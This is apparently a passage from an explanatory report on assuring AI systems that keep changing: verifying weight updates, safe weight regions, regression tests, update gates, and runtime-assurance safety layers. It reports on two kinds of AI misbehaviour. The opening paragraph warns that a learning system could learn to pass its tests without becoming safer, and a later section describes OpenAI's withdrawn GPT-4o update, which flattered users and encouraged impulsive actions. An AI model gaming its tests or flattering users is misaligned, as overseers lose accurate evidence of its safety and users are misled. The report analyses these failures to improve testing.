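Frequent retesting only partly solves the problem. Barez warns that a system which learns from every interaction would also learn from its tests, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest switching off learning during each test, which would prevent this. They also propose letting trial copies learn from simulated users before release, to find out how the system might develop.

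Such trials could miss important outcomes. Two almost identical copies might come to behave very differently after slightly different conversations. The system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the trials might reach only the harmless ones. No number of good runs would rule out a danger, although a single bad run would prove that one exists. Nobody yet knows how common either problem is in real systems.

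### Which products learn in their weights?

As of late 2026, the leading chatbots probably do not change their weights during conversations. Barez wrote in January that Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 did not update their weights from talking to users. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as already in wide use and changes to weights after release as still under research. They gave ChatGPT's memory between conversations as an example of stored information. This may have changed since May.

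Cursor is the clearest documented example of a widely used product whose weights have repeatedly changed in response to its users, although the changes were made between frozen versions. In July 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. By 30 November Cursor had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether the five-hour retraining cycle continues under the new name.

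## Can a proof about one version hold for the next?

A proof about a neural network usually applies to only one set of weights, so developers need a new proof each time they retrain the network, and proving one property can take days. Researchers can reduce this work by reusing parts of the old proof or by proving the property for a range of weights in advance. In the second case, changes within the range need no new proof.

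### How to bound a network's output

Formal verification starts with a region of inputs and a requirement that the output must meet for every input in it. A program called a verifier then calculates how low or high the output can go. Take a network with only one node, which computes:

*y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1

Suppose *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, *x*₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, and *y* must be positive. The smallest *x*₁ and the largest *x*₂ give the lowest output, 0.8 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.5, so the requirement holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region.

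The same calculation can allow for changes to the network. If the two weights and the constant may each move by up to *δ*, the lowest possible output is:

(2 − *δ*) × 0.4 − (1 + *δ*) × 0.3 + (1 − *δ*) = 1.5 − 1.7*δ*

This stays positive while *δ* is below about 0.88. The proof therefore covers a later version with weights of 1.5 and −1.4 and a constant of 0.6, even if nobody anticipated it.

Real networks have many layers of nodes. Most of the networks in this field use a rule called ReLU, which replaces a node's value with zero if it is negative. The simplest way to handle layers is interval bound propagation, in which the verifier calculates the lowest and highest values each node in the first layer can take, uses those ranges as the inputs to the second layer, and continues to the output. This takes little computation, at most four times as much as running the network once, according to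 *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025).

However, interval bounds ignore how the values of different nodes are related. Suppose one node computes *a* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, another computes *b* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the output is *a* − *b*. In the region above, *a* is between 0.5 and 0.9 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.5, so the interval method puts the output between 0 and 0.8. But *x*₁ cancels out, so the output is 2*x*₂, which is between 0.2 and 0.6. The interval range is too wide because it allows *x*₁ to be 0.4 in one node and 0.6 in the other. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the calculated range can be too wide to prove anything useful.

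Verifiers deal with this by branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases. If the output *a* − *b* must be at least 0.1, the interval method fails at first because its lower bound is 0. If the verifier splits the range of *x*₁ at 0.5, the lower bound is 0.1 in each half, which completes the proof. When a case still fails, the verifier splits it again or finds a counterexample, an actual input that breaks the requirement.

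A verifier can also split on a ReLU node, with one case where the node's value is negative and one where it isn't. Once it has split every node, the calculation is exact. But a network with 300 such nodes could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a good verifier has to pick the few splits that matter. The leading verifiers also get tighter bounds by bounding each node with linear formulas in the inputs, which would have shown immediately that *x*₁ cancels out in the example.

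### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, compares verifiers every year on a common set of problems. In the main part of the 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems, with average time limits of between 20 seconds and 20 minutes depending on the type of problem. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on some of the problems were:

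| What the network does | Weights | Property | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 186 | 100% |
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in a set range or moves in the right direction | 62 | 100% |
| Classifies photos (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 | 100% |
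| Classifies small photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 200 | 80% |
| Classifies small photos with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 200 | 62% |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 45 | 80%, all by counterexample |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, had 138 million weights, far fewer than the billions in a large language model. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify, partly because their arithmetic is more complicated. The two sets of 200 problems excluded many easy images, so these percentages do not show how many ordinary photos a verifier could handle.

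The designer of a separate set of networks trained them to resist small changes to the pixels, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network. One network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier proved that the label would stay correct even if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, or about 0.8%. A network of the same design, trained to resist changes of 8/255, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove the property for 35.5%. Networks that resist larger changes can be much less accurate.

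Verifiers are software too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, while a tool called Agate made 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But the designers had removed most of the images with counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof there. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

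Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers but computers round theirs. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a limit can depend on how the computer runs the network. A proof about the trained model that leaves only a tiny margin might not hold for the converted copy on a ship's computer.

### Reusing the work of an earlier proof

When a network changes only slightly, the splits that worked for the old version often work for the new one. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a verifier called IVAN on this idea. It records the splits in the original proof as a tree whose branches each end in a case the verifier could settle. For the new version, IVAN starts from those final cases rather than the whole problem. It also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time and prioritizes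 the ones that helped most.

Ugare and colleagues give an example of proof reuse on a network with four ReLU nodes. The original proof needed bounds for nine cases, counting those the verifier later split. Verifying a slightly changed network from scratch also took nine. Starting from the final cases of the old proof took five, and removing the unhelpful splits as well reduced this to three.

IVAN still gives the same guarantee as a new proof. The final cases only specify which nodes have negative values, so together they cover every input whatever the weights are. IVAN recalculates the bounds for each case with the new weights and splits further where necessary. A poor choice of splits wastes time but cannot make a false property look true. The new network must have the same layout of nodes as the old one.

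The researchers tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 nodes after rounding the weights. For image classifiers, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as the ordinary verifier with 16-bit rounding, and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast with the coarser 8-bit rounding. In the best single case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The gains came mostly from hard problems, and easy ones sometimes took slightly longer because IVAN had to store the tree.

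When the researchers changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as starting from scratch, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2% changes were larger overall than those from ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test fine-tuned networks. Version 2 of the ship's camera network, which was trained on a season of new images, might therefore benefit less than the tests suggest.

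More recent studies have applied similar ideas to related questions about one network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses the final cases when the next question involves a slightly different set of inputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of node states that an earlier search ruled out, so the verifier can skip them. Unlike IVAN's cases, these ruled-out combinations depend on the network's weights, so they could become possible in a new version.

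Another approach is to bound the difference between two versions. Suppose a verifier has proved that version 1 of the camera network gives a score below 0.70 for every image in some region. If it can also prove that the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.05 in that region, version 2's score must stay below 0.75, which is below the reporting threshold of 0.8. Ugare and colleagues describe an existing tool, ReluDiff, that calculates such differences. The 2026 competition introduced a standard format for properties that involve several networks.

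In one situation, the old proof is enough by itself. Ugare and colleagues proved that the old cases still work if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough:

‖*E*‖ ≤ *m*/(‖*C*‖*η*)

Here ‖*E*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights, and *m* is the smallest margin by which the old proof met the requirement. *C* lists how much each output counts in the property, and *η* is the largest possible size of the input to the last layer. In the one-node example, *m* is 1.5, ‖*C*‖ is 1 and *η* is √(0.6² + 0.3²), or about 0.67. If the constant stays fixed, the two weights can therefore change until ‖*E*‖ reaches 2.2 before anyone needs to calculate a new bound.

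### Regions of weights that are safe in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extended this idea to changes in any layer. They look for a region of weights, *T*, that contains the current weights and in which every possible version of the network meets the requirement. For the ship's camera, the condition would be:

*e*(*w*′, *s*, *D*) ≤ 0.01 for every *w*′ in *T*

The region in their experiments is a box, which means that each weight has its own interval. The method works as follows:

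1. Train the network on its first task, and set aside some labelled examples.
2. Give each weight an interval around its current value. For each example, use interval bounds to find the lowest score that the right answer could receive from any weights in the box, and the highest score that each wrong answer could receive. Count the example as correct only if the right answer still wins.
3. Widen the intervals as far as possible while keeping the error, counted in this way, below the limit.
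4. In later training, whenever an update takes a weight outside its interval, move the weight back to the nearest end.

The one-node network shows why this works. If its weights and constant may each move by up to 0.8, the output stays above 1.5 − 1.36 = 0.14. If later training would raise the first weight from 2 to 3.1, the program sets it to the limit of 2.8 instead, so the output is still positive for every input in the region.

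This guarantee holds for any training data and training method, so it suits online adaptation. Even if a careless or hostile officer gave the camera wrong labels for months, its error rate on the original mix of vessels would not exceed the limit. The system only has to keep each weight within its interval, which takes very little time.

However, the guarantee concerns an average, so a network that stays within the 1% limit could still start to misclassify every ferry of a rare type, if that type makes up less than 1% of the vessels. The guarantee also does not ensure that the network will learn anything new, since a network that never changes satisfies it too.

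The guarantee also depends on having enough examples. The limit applies to all the vessels the camera might see, but the calculation uses a sample of *N* images. To be confident of the result with a probability of at least 1 − *β*, the developers must keep the worst-case error in the sample below the limit by at least:

√(ln(1/*β*)/(2*N*))

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, which exceeds the 1% limit, so even a perfect result would not be enough. If the worst-case error in the sample were 0.7%, the developers would need about 166,000 images. A formula that accounted for how rare the errors are would require fewer, but a strict limit will always need a large sample.

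### How much the network can still learn

A safe box is useful only if the network can still improve inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this by teaching a small network to recognise two handwritten digits, then two more, without letting it forget the first pair. In the hardest version, the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen so far. An ordinary box was so restrictive that the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair.

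The researchers found that the largest box was often not the best one. The program tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while leaving the important weights almost fixed. The results were much better when the researchers used some examples of the second pair to identify the weights the network would need to change. They froze the other 82.5% of the weights and built the box around the rest, which raised average accuracy on the second pair to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. A developer could do the same only with some idea of what the system will have to learn next.

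Deep networks are harder because interval bounds become looser with each layer. A small change in an early layer can greatly widen the calculated range of the output, so the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change. In the larger experiments, the researchers avoided this by keeping most of the model fixed. They used language models from OpenAI and other companies to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained only a single layer on top to detect hate speech or classify opinions. The results were often close to those of a standard method for reducing forgetting, and the researchers could also guarantee a minimum accuracy on the original task. But these guarantees covered only changes to the top layer, and would not apply if a company updated the language model underneath.

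The extra time was modest for small networks. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training, and finding the box took 13 of the 43.

A safe box could also prevent grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only later learns to generalise. The weights can change a great deal between the two stages, so a small box calculated at the first stage may leave out the later, better weights. Developers should therefore finish the main training before they calculate a box.

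### Several tasks in a row

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built on InterContiNet, a method from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) for training a network on a series of tasks without catastrophic forgetting. Each task has a region of weights that give good results, and a network that must do every task well needs weights that lie in all of these regions. The regions can have any shape, so finding where they overlap is extremely hard in general.

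InterContiNet avoids this problem by allowing only boxes. The overlap of two boxes is always another box, and a computer can find it quickly by comparing the intervals one weight at a time. If the first task allows a weight to be between 0.2 and 0.7, and the second allows 0.5 to 0.9, that weight can take any value from 0.5 to 0.7 while the network learns the third. Each new task can only shrink the box, so the network gradually becomes less able to learn.

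InterContiNet starts with a large box that may be unsafe and shrinks it until the network is accurate enough, while the newer method looks for the largest safe box. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, InterContiNet's intervals often collapse to almost nothing. It also needed very different settings for different problems, with one learning rate ranging from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. In their timing test with two pairs of digits, InterContiNet took 70 seconds and their own method took 43. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, but InterContiNet's extreme settings suggest that it is difficult to use.

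Storing old examples can restore some of the lost room to change the weights. With data from every earlier task, the program can calculate a new box around the current weights instead of keeping the overlap of all the old boxes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that this greatly improved accuracy in the harder tests, with up to 15,000 stored examples. Privacy rules or limited storage may prevent developers from keeping the old data.

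### Properties that nobody can write down

All of these methods need a precise requirement, and the most important one for the ship's camera is that it should not report a civilian vessel as military. To prove this for all images, a verifier would need a formula that identifies every image of a civilian vessel from the pixel values alone. Nobody can write such a formula, which is why a network has to be trained for the task.

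Engineers therefore prove a substitute property, usually that small changes to a particular image do not alter its label. This does not show that the label is correct. If the network mistakes a ferry for a warship, the verifier may prove that the network makes the same mistake for every slightly changed version of that image.

The regions in such proofs are also very small. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covered movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre by a camera in a room. A camera on a ship at sea moves much further than that between images. Even if the developers proved the property around each of their 10,000 test images, a photo of an unfamiliar ferry would almost certainly fall outside every region.

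Adding a second network that generates images can help cover more realistic changes. In another set of problems, such a network drew a vehicle at a chosen distance on a road, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. A verifier can then check ranges of distance instead of ranges of pixel values. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and nobody can prove that these include every image a real camera would capture.

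Proofs are most useful when a system has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition take five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write requirements that cover whole ranges of situations. One such requirement is that the network must advise a right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Engineers can check the same requirement again for every new version.

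A safe region of weights does not solve the problem for the ship's camera either. It uses labelled images instead of a formula, so its guarantee applies only to the mix of vessels those images represent. The guarantee would not hold, for example, on a coast where the ferries are grey. For such cases, the developers need statistical tests on new images or a fixed safety layer that limits what the system can do when the network is wrong.

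## How should a new version be tested before it replaces the old one?

Before version 2 of the ship's camera network replaces version 1, its developers rerun a fixed set of old test cases. They then measure the error rate on fresh images, compare the two versions image by image, and run version 2 alongside version 1 at sea. If version 2 passes these tests, they install it on a few ships first and keep version 1 ready in case they need to switch back.

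### Fixed regression tests

In software engineering, a regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it. A regression test runs the same cases on every version to find such failures. For the camera, the cases might be 500 images of vessels that an earlier version mislabelled at sea, along with images of vessels for which a mistake would be especially serious, such as hospital ships. The developers might require version 2 to label all of them correctly.

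Because the cases never change, a new failure points to the update. But the developers chose these images for their importance, so the results don't show how often version 2 will make mistakes at sea. The set should also include any properties that the developers proved for version 1. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can lose robustness as well as accuracy. For example, version 2 might still label a ferry correctly but give a different answer after a tiny pixel change that did not affect version 1.

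Language models are harder to test this way because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 exam questions to two versions of Llama, asked each question ten times, and compared the results with those from a single run. The single run missed 42% of the questions on which the success rate had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would have been enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

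### Fresh images and sample size

To estimate the error rate, the developers need images that played no part in training or in choosing between candidate versions. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* independent images right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developers want at most a 5% chance of passing a version whose error rate is exactly 1%, so they need:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

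A test on 299 civilian vessels with no errors supports the claim that the error rate on such vessels is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting "below 0.1%" takes 2,995 vessels with no errors. The vessels must all be different and drawn from the mix the camera will be used on. Three hundred frames of one ferry would give little more evidence than one image, because the network would probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong.

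A small test with no errors allowed also rejects many good versions. A version with a true error rate of 0.7%, which meets the 1% limit, has only a 12% chance of making no errors on 299 vessels. The developers can allow one error if they test 473 vessels, or two if they test 628. With 10,000 they can allow 83, and the same version would pass about 94% of the time. The main benefit of extra images is therefore that fewer good versions fail by chance.

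### Comparison with the old version

A new version can make fewer mistakes on average and still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these negative flips. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the images, but they differed on 10.4%. Replacing one with the other would make about 5% of the images newly wrong and about 5% newly right, with no change in average accuracy.

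Suppose the developers test both versions of the vessel classifier on the same 10,000 fresh images of civilian vessels:

| Type of vessel | Images | Version 1 errors | Version 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey fishing boats | 600 | 55 | 5 |
| Ferries | 400 | 2 | 38 |
| Others | 9,000 | 13 | 12 |
| All | 10,000 | 70 | 55 |

In version 2, the overall error rate falls from 0.70% to 0.55%, which meets the 1% limit, but the error rate on ferries rises from 0.5% to 9.5%.

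A paired comparison uses the images on which exactly one version is wrong. If both versions are wrong on 10 images, version 1 alone is wrong on 60 and version 2 alone on 45. If the versions were equally good, each of these 105 errors would be equally likely to come from either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time. The test is therefore only weak evidence that version 2 is better overall, though it is strong evidence that version 2 is worse on ferries.

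Pairing can also save work. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a test for model updates, describes a method in which people label only the images on which two versions disagree. For the vessel classifier, people would label 105 images instead of 10,000. Those labels are enough to compare the versions, but not to check the 1% limit, because nobody would look at the images that both versions get wrong.

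The same thing happens with the largest language models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test:

| Update | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
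|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, the same method found no reliable changes, so chance does not explain these results. However, they had chosen sets of questions that the models sometimes got wrong, and answers to everyday requests might change less. The 3.9-point drop in instruction following almost disappeared when they ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that reads the model's answers.

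Developers can train a new version to keep the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues did this by penalising differences from the old version's outputs, especially on images that the old version got right. Negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of test images, while the new version's overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

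### Trial, staged release and rollback

In a trial alongside the old version, both networks receive the live images, but the officers see only version 1's labels. The developers then study the cases where the versions disagree. The trial can reveal problems that stored images would miss, such as trouble with unfamiliar waters or delays on the ship's computer. It does not show how officers would respond to version 2's labels, because they never see them.

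A staged release puts version 2 into real use on a few ships. The earlier formula also shows how long this stage should last. If a fault affects one civilian vessel in 1,000, the ships must meet 2,995 vessels to have a 95% chance of encountering it. Three ships that each meet 100 civilian vessels a day would need about ten days, and someone would still have to notice the mistake.

A rollback puts version 1 back into service. The developers need to have kept its weights and settings, and should practise the switch beforehand. They also need to remove any mistaken labels that version 2 has stored.

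Another option is to keep both versions running and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with small open language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), sending 10% of requests to the old model. In one programming test, this caught 29% of the negative flips and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it caught 31% but brought no clear overall gain, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The best way to identify risky requests varied with the task and the update, and Sheng and Lu chose it after seeing the results.

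### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the tests. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

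Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update.

The staged release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, which gave OpenAI little time to find the problem while few people were affected. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

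More tests of the same kind might not have helped. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) calculates that if two tests each pass 20% of harmful updates, only 4% pass both when the tests' mistakes are independent, but 20% pass both when the tests make the same mistakes. OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to judge it in the A/B test, so an answer that pleased users for the wrong reasons could do well in both. The expert testers' judgement was more independent, which is a good reason to have given it more weight.

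OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. The company's own account gives no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

### Repeated updates

A test that is reliable for one update becomes less so over a series of them. Suppose the developers propose twelve independent updates, each with an error rate exactly at the 1% limit, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one passes is:

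1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. Each update may then have only a 0.42% chance of wrongly passing, so it must be tested on 546 vessels without an error instead of 299. If the developers don't know how many updates there will be, they can allow 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second, halving the allowance each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The twelfth update would then need 1,126 vessels without an error.

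Small losses can also add up. Developers often accept an update that is slightly worse in one respect if it is better in another, but a long series of such updates can make a system worse in every respect. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this effect, called bio-creep, in simulations of a diagnostic program. Each proposed update lowered either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25. The rules allowed a loss of up to 5 points in one measure if the other improved. The average results were:

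| Rule for approving an update | Versions approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never approve one | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Comparing only with the first version worked here, but it failed in a second simulation where the program improved and then alternately got worse and better. The program's final sensitivity was 0.749 under this rule, compared with 0.799 under the strictest rule. When the updates were mostly good, the strictest rule led to almost the same final sensitivity as approving everything (0.952 compared with 0.958), but the average over the whole period was lower (0.825 compared with 0.922) because patients waited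 longer for the improvements. The strictest rule also worked poorly when the relative quality of the versions kept changing.

Reusing one test set can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the developers train 20 candidates that all have a true error rate of 1% but make independent mistakes. If they test them all on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, its measured error rate will be about 0.8% on average, through luck alone. On fresh images, its error rate would again be about 1%. Developers who repeatedly look at the test results may also tune later versions to that set without meaning to. They should therefore use one set to choose between candidates and keep another only for the final test, replacing it once its results have influenced further training.

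### Automatic update gates

Some systems run a release test automatically and accept an update only if it passes. Such a test is called an update gate. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents in business software that checks each category of task separately. In every category *c*, the pass rate of the new version must satisfy:

new rate ≥ (1 − *ε*) × old rate

If no candidate passes, the old version stays. With *ε* = 0.02, the vessel classifier would have to label at least 97.5% of ferries correctly. Version 2 labels 90.5% correctly, so this gate would reject it despite its better average. The guarantee covers only the cases the gate runs, which are a sample of the full collection.

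*TAME* (2026) reviews several gates that use statistical tests. One of them, SAGE, accepts an update if a paired test shows an improvement and the update loses only a limited share of the tasks the old version could do. In all 20 settings its developers tried, SAGE achieved higher final scores than the simpler rule of keeping any update that scores better. But Hu and Tang found in a separate study that the gates they tested did no better than this rule over whole runs. SAGE's guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the risk of a wrong acceptance grows with the number of updates.

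*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses the whole series of updates. In its simulations, an AI developer kept revising a program that drew conclusions from study data, with a 5% limit on the program's error rate. A gate that checked every update against a large set of simulated situations let through no version above the limit in 20 runs. Every run let through at least one when there was no gate or the gate only checked for improvement. The successful gate needed 500,000 simulated studies in each of up to 936 situations per update. The ship's developers could not do this reliably, because they have no simulator that reproduces everything a camera might see at sea.

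A gate can also be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) simulated a robot that learned to push objects, and allowed 2,000 trials to check each stage of learning. A gate that compared the old and new versions in pairs accepted 31.6% of the updates, while one with a more cautious formula accepted none. But the robot learned best with no gate, when it accepted every update and kept practising old examples.

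*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* gives a condition for when a gate leaves a system better off on average:

*παG* > (1 − *π*)*βL*

Here *π* is the share of updates that are beneficial, *G* is their average gain, and *L* is the average loss from the others. The gate accepts a share *α* of the beneficial updates and *β* of the harmful ones. If half the updates are beneficial, the average loss is three times the average gain, and the gate accepts 60% of the beneficial updates, it must accept fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. For a system that identifies military targets, *L* could be so large that *β* would have to be extremely small.

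An alternative to a gate is to restrict training to a safe box of weights. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method to agents that learn by trial and error. Engineers list the dangerous actions in each situation, such as stepping into a hole in the ice in a simple grid game. The program then finds a box of weights within which the agent never chooses a listed action. In two such games, agents learned new versions of the task and provably stayed safe in the original one. Agents trained with a common method that only discourages changes to important weights lost their safe behaviour. The guarantee does not cover new dangers in the new task.

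### What survives in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Retraining can invalidate that argument, but rebuilding the whole case for every version takes a lot of work. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to keep the parts that still apply.

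The method starts when the developers write the first safety case. They go through its assumptions and decide which changes would undermine the case. If it assumes that the system encounters a certain type of object once every ten hours, for example, they set up a monitor that raises an alert when the object appears more often. A review starts when there is an alert or when a developer wants to improve the model. Experts work out which parts of the case the change affects and record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it. If they do retrain it, they plan the training so that as much of the old case as possible still applies.

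The York team's safety cases follow AMLAS, its own six-stage method for machine learning. For the vessel classifier, the review might come out like this:

| Part of the safety case | After retraining on images of fishing boats |
|---|---|
| The camera's role in the ship's safety | Still applies if the officers use the camera in the same way |
| Requirements, including the 1% limit | Still apply |
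| Data | Evidence about the old images still applies, but the developers must show that the new images are suitable and have correct labels |
| Training | Evidence about any layers that stayed fixed may still apply |
| Verification | The developers must test the whole network again |
| Deployment | The developers must check the installed copy and update the monitors |

The hardest question is how much it helps to keep the earlier layers fixed. Even if they are identical in both versions, the retrained layers can use their output differently, so version 2 can still fail on ferries. Reusing the old test results would require additional proof, for example that the new weights lie inside a safe box and that the mix of vessels is the same. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for re-assuring only part of an incrementally trained model, and they offer no guidance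 on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use.

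## Can a fixed safety layer guard a component that keeps changing?

Retesting every version takes time, and a system that learns online has no separate versions to test. Engineers can instead put the learned component behind a simple, fixed safety layer. They verify the layer once, and it keeps the system within set limits however the component changes. This design, called runtime assurance, works well for limits on speed, height and distance. It is much less useful when a vision system mislabels an object.

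### Monitor, backup and switch

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the parts. A primary controller does the job, and nobody has to verify it fully. A monitor checks whether its commands are safe. A backup controller can bring the system to safety, usually by doing something unambitious such as braking. In the Simplex architecture, a switch hands control entirely from one controller to the other. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as:

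*u*act = *u*des if *x*⁺ is in *C*S, and *u*act = *u*b otherwise

Here *u*des is the command from the primary controller, *u*b the command from the backup, and *u*act the command the machine receives. *x*⁺ is the predicted state of the machine one time step after executing *u*des, and *C*S is the set of safe states.

Suppose a port truck has a learned controller and a separate speed limiter set at 10 m/s. Its brakes start to work 0.5 seconds after a monitor detects a problem, then slow it at 5 m/s². The truck travels 10 × 0.5 = 5 m during the delay and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 15 m to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m, the monitor must act before the measured gap to an obstacle falls to 16 m.

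This calculation does not use the learned controller's weights, so 16 m is still enough even if the developers retrained the controller overnight or it learned bad behaviour from a week of unusual traffic. The result does depend on the speed limiter, because the monitor has to allow for the worst command the controller could give. Without the limiter, if the controller accelerated the truck at 3 m/s² during the delay, the truck would reach 11.5 m/s and need 18.6 m to stop.

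Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes, and that a more complex controller does not make the verification harder.

The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responds to the aircraft's path and the terrain, so it did not matter why the pilot had stopped flying.

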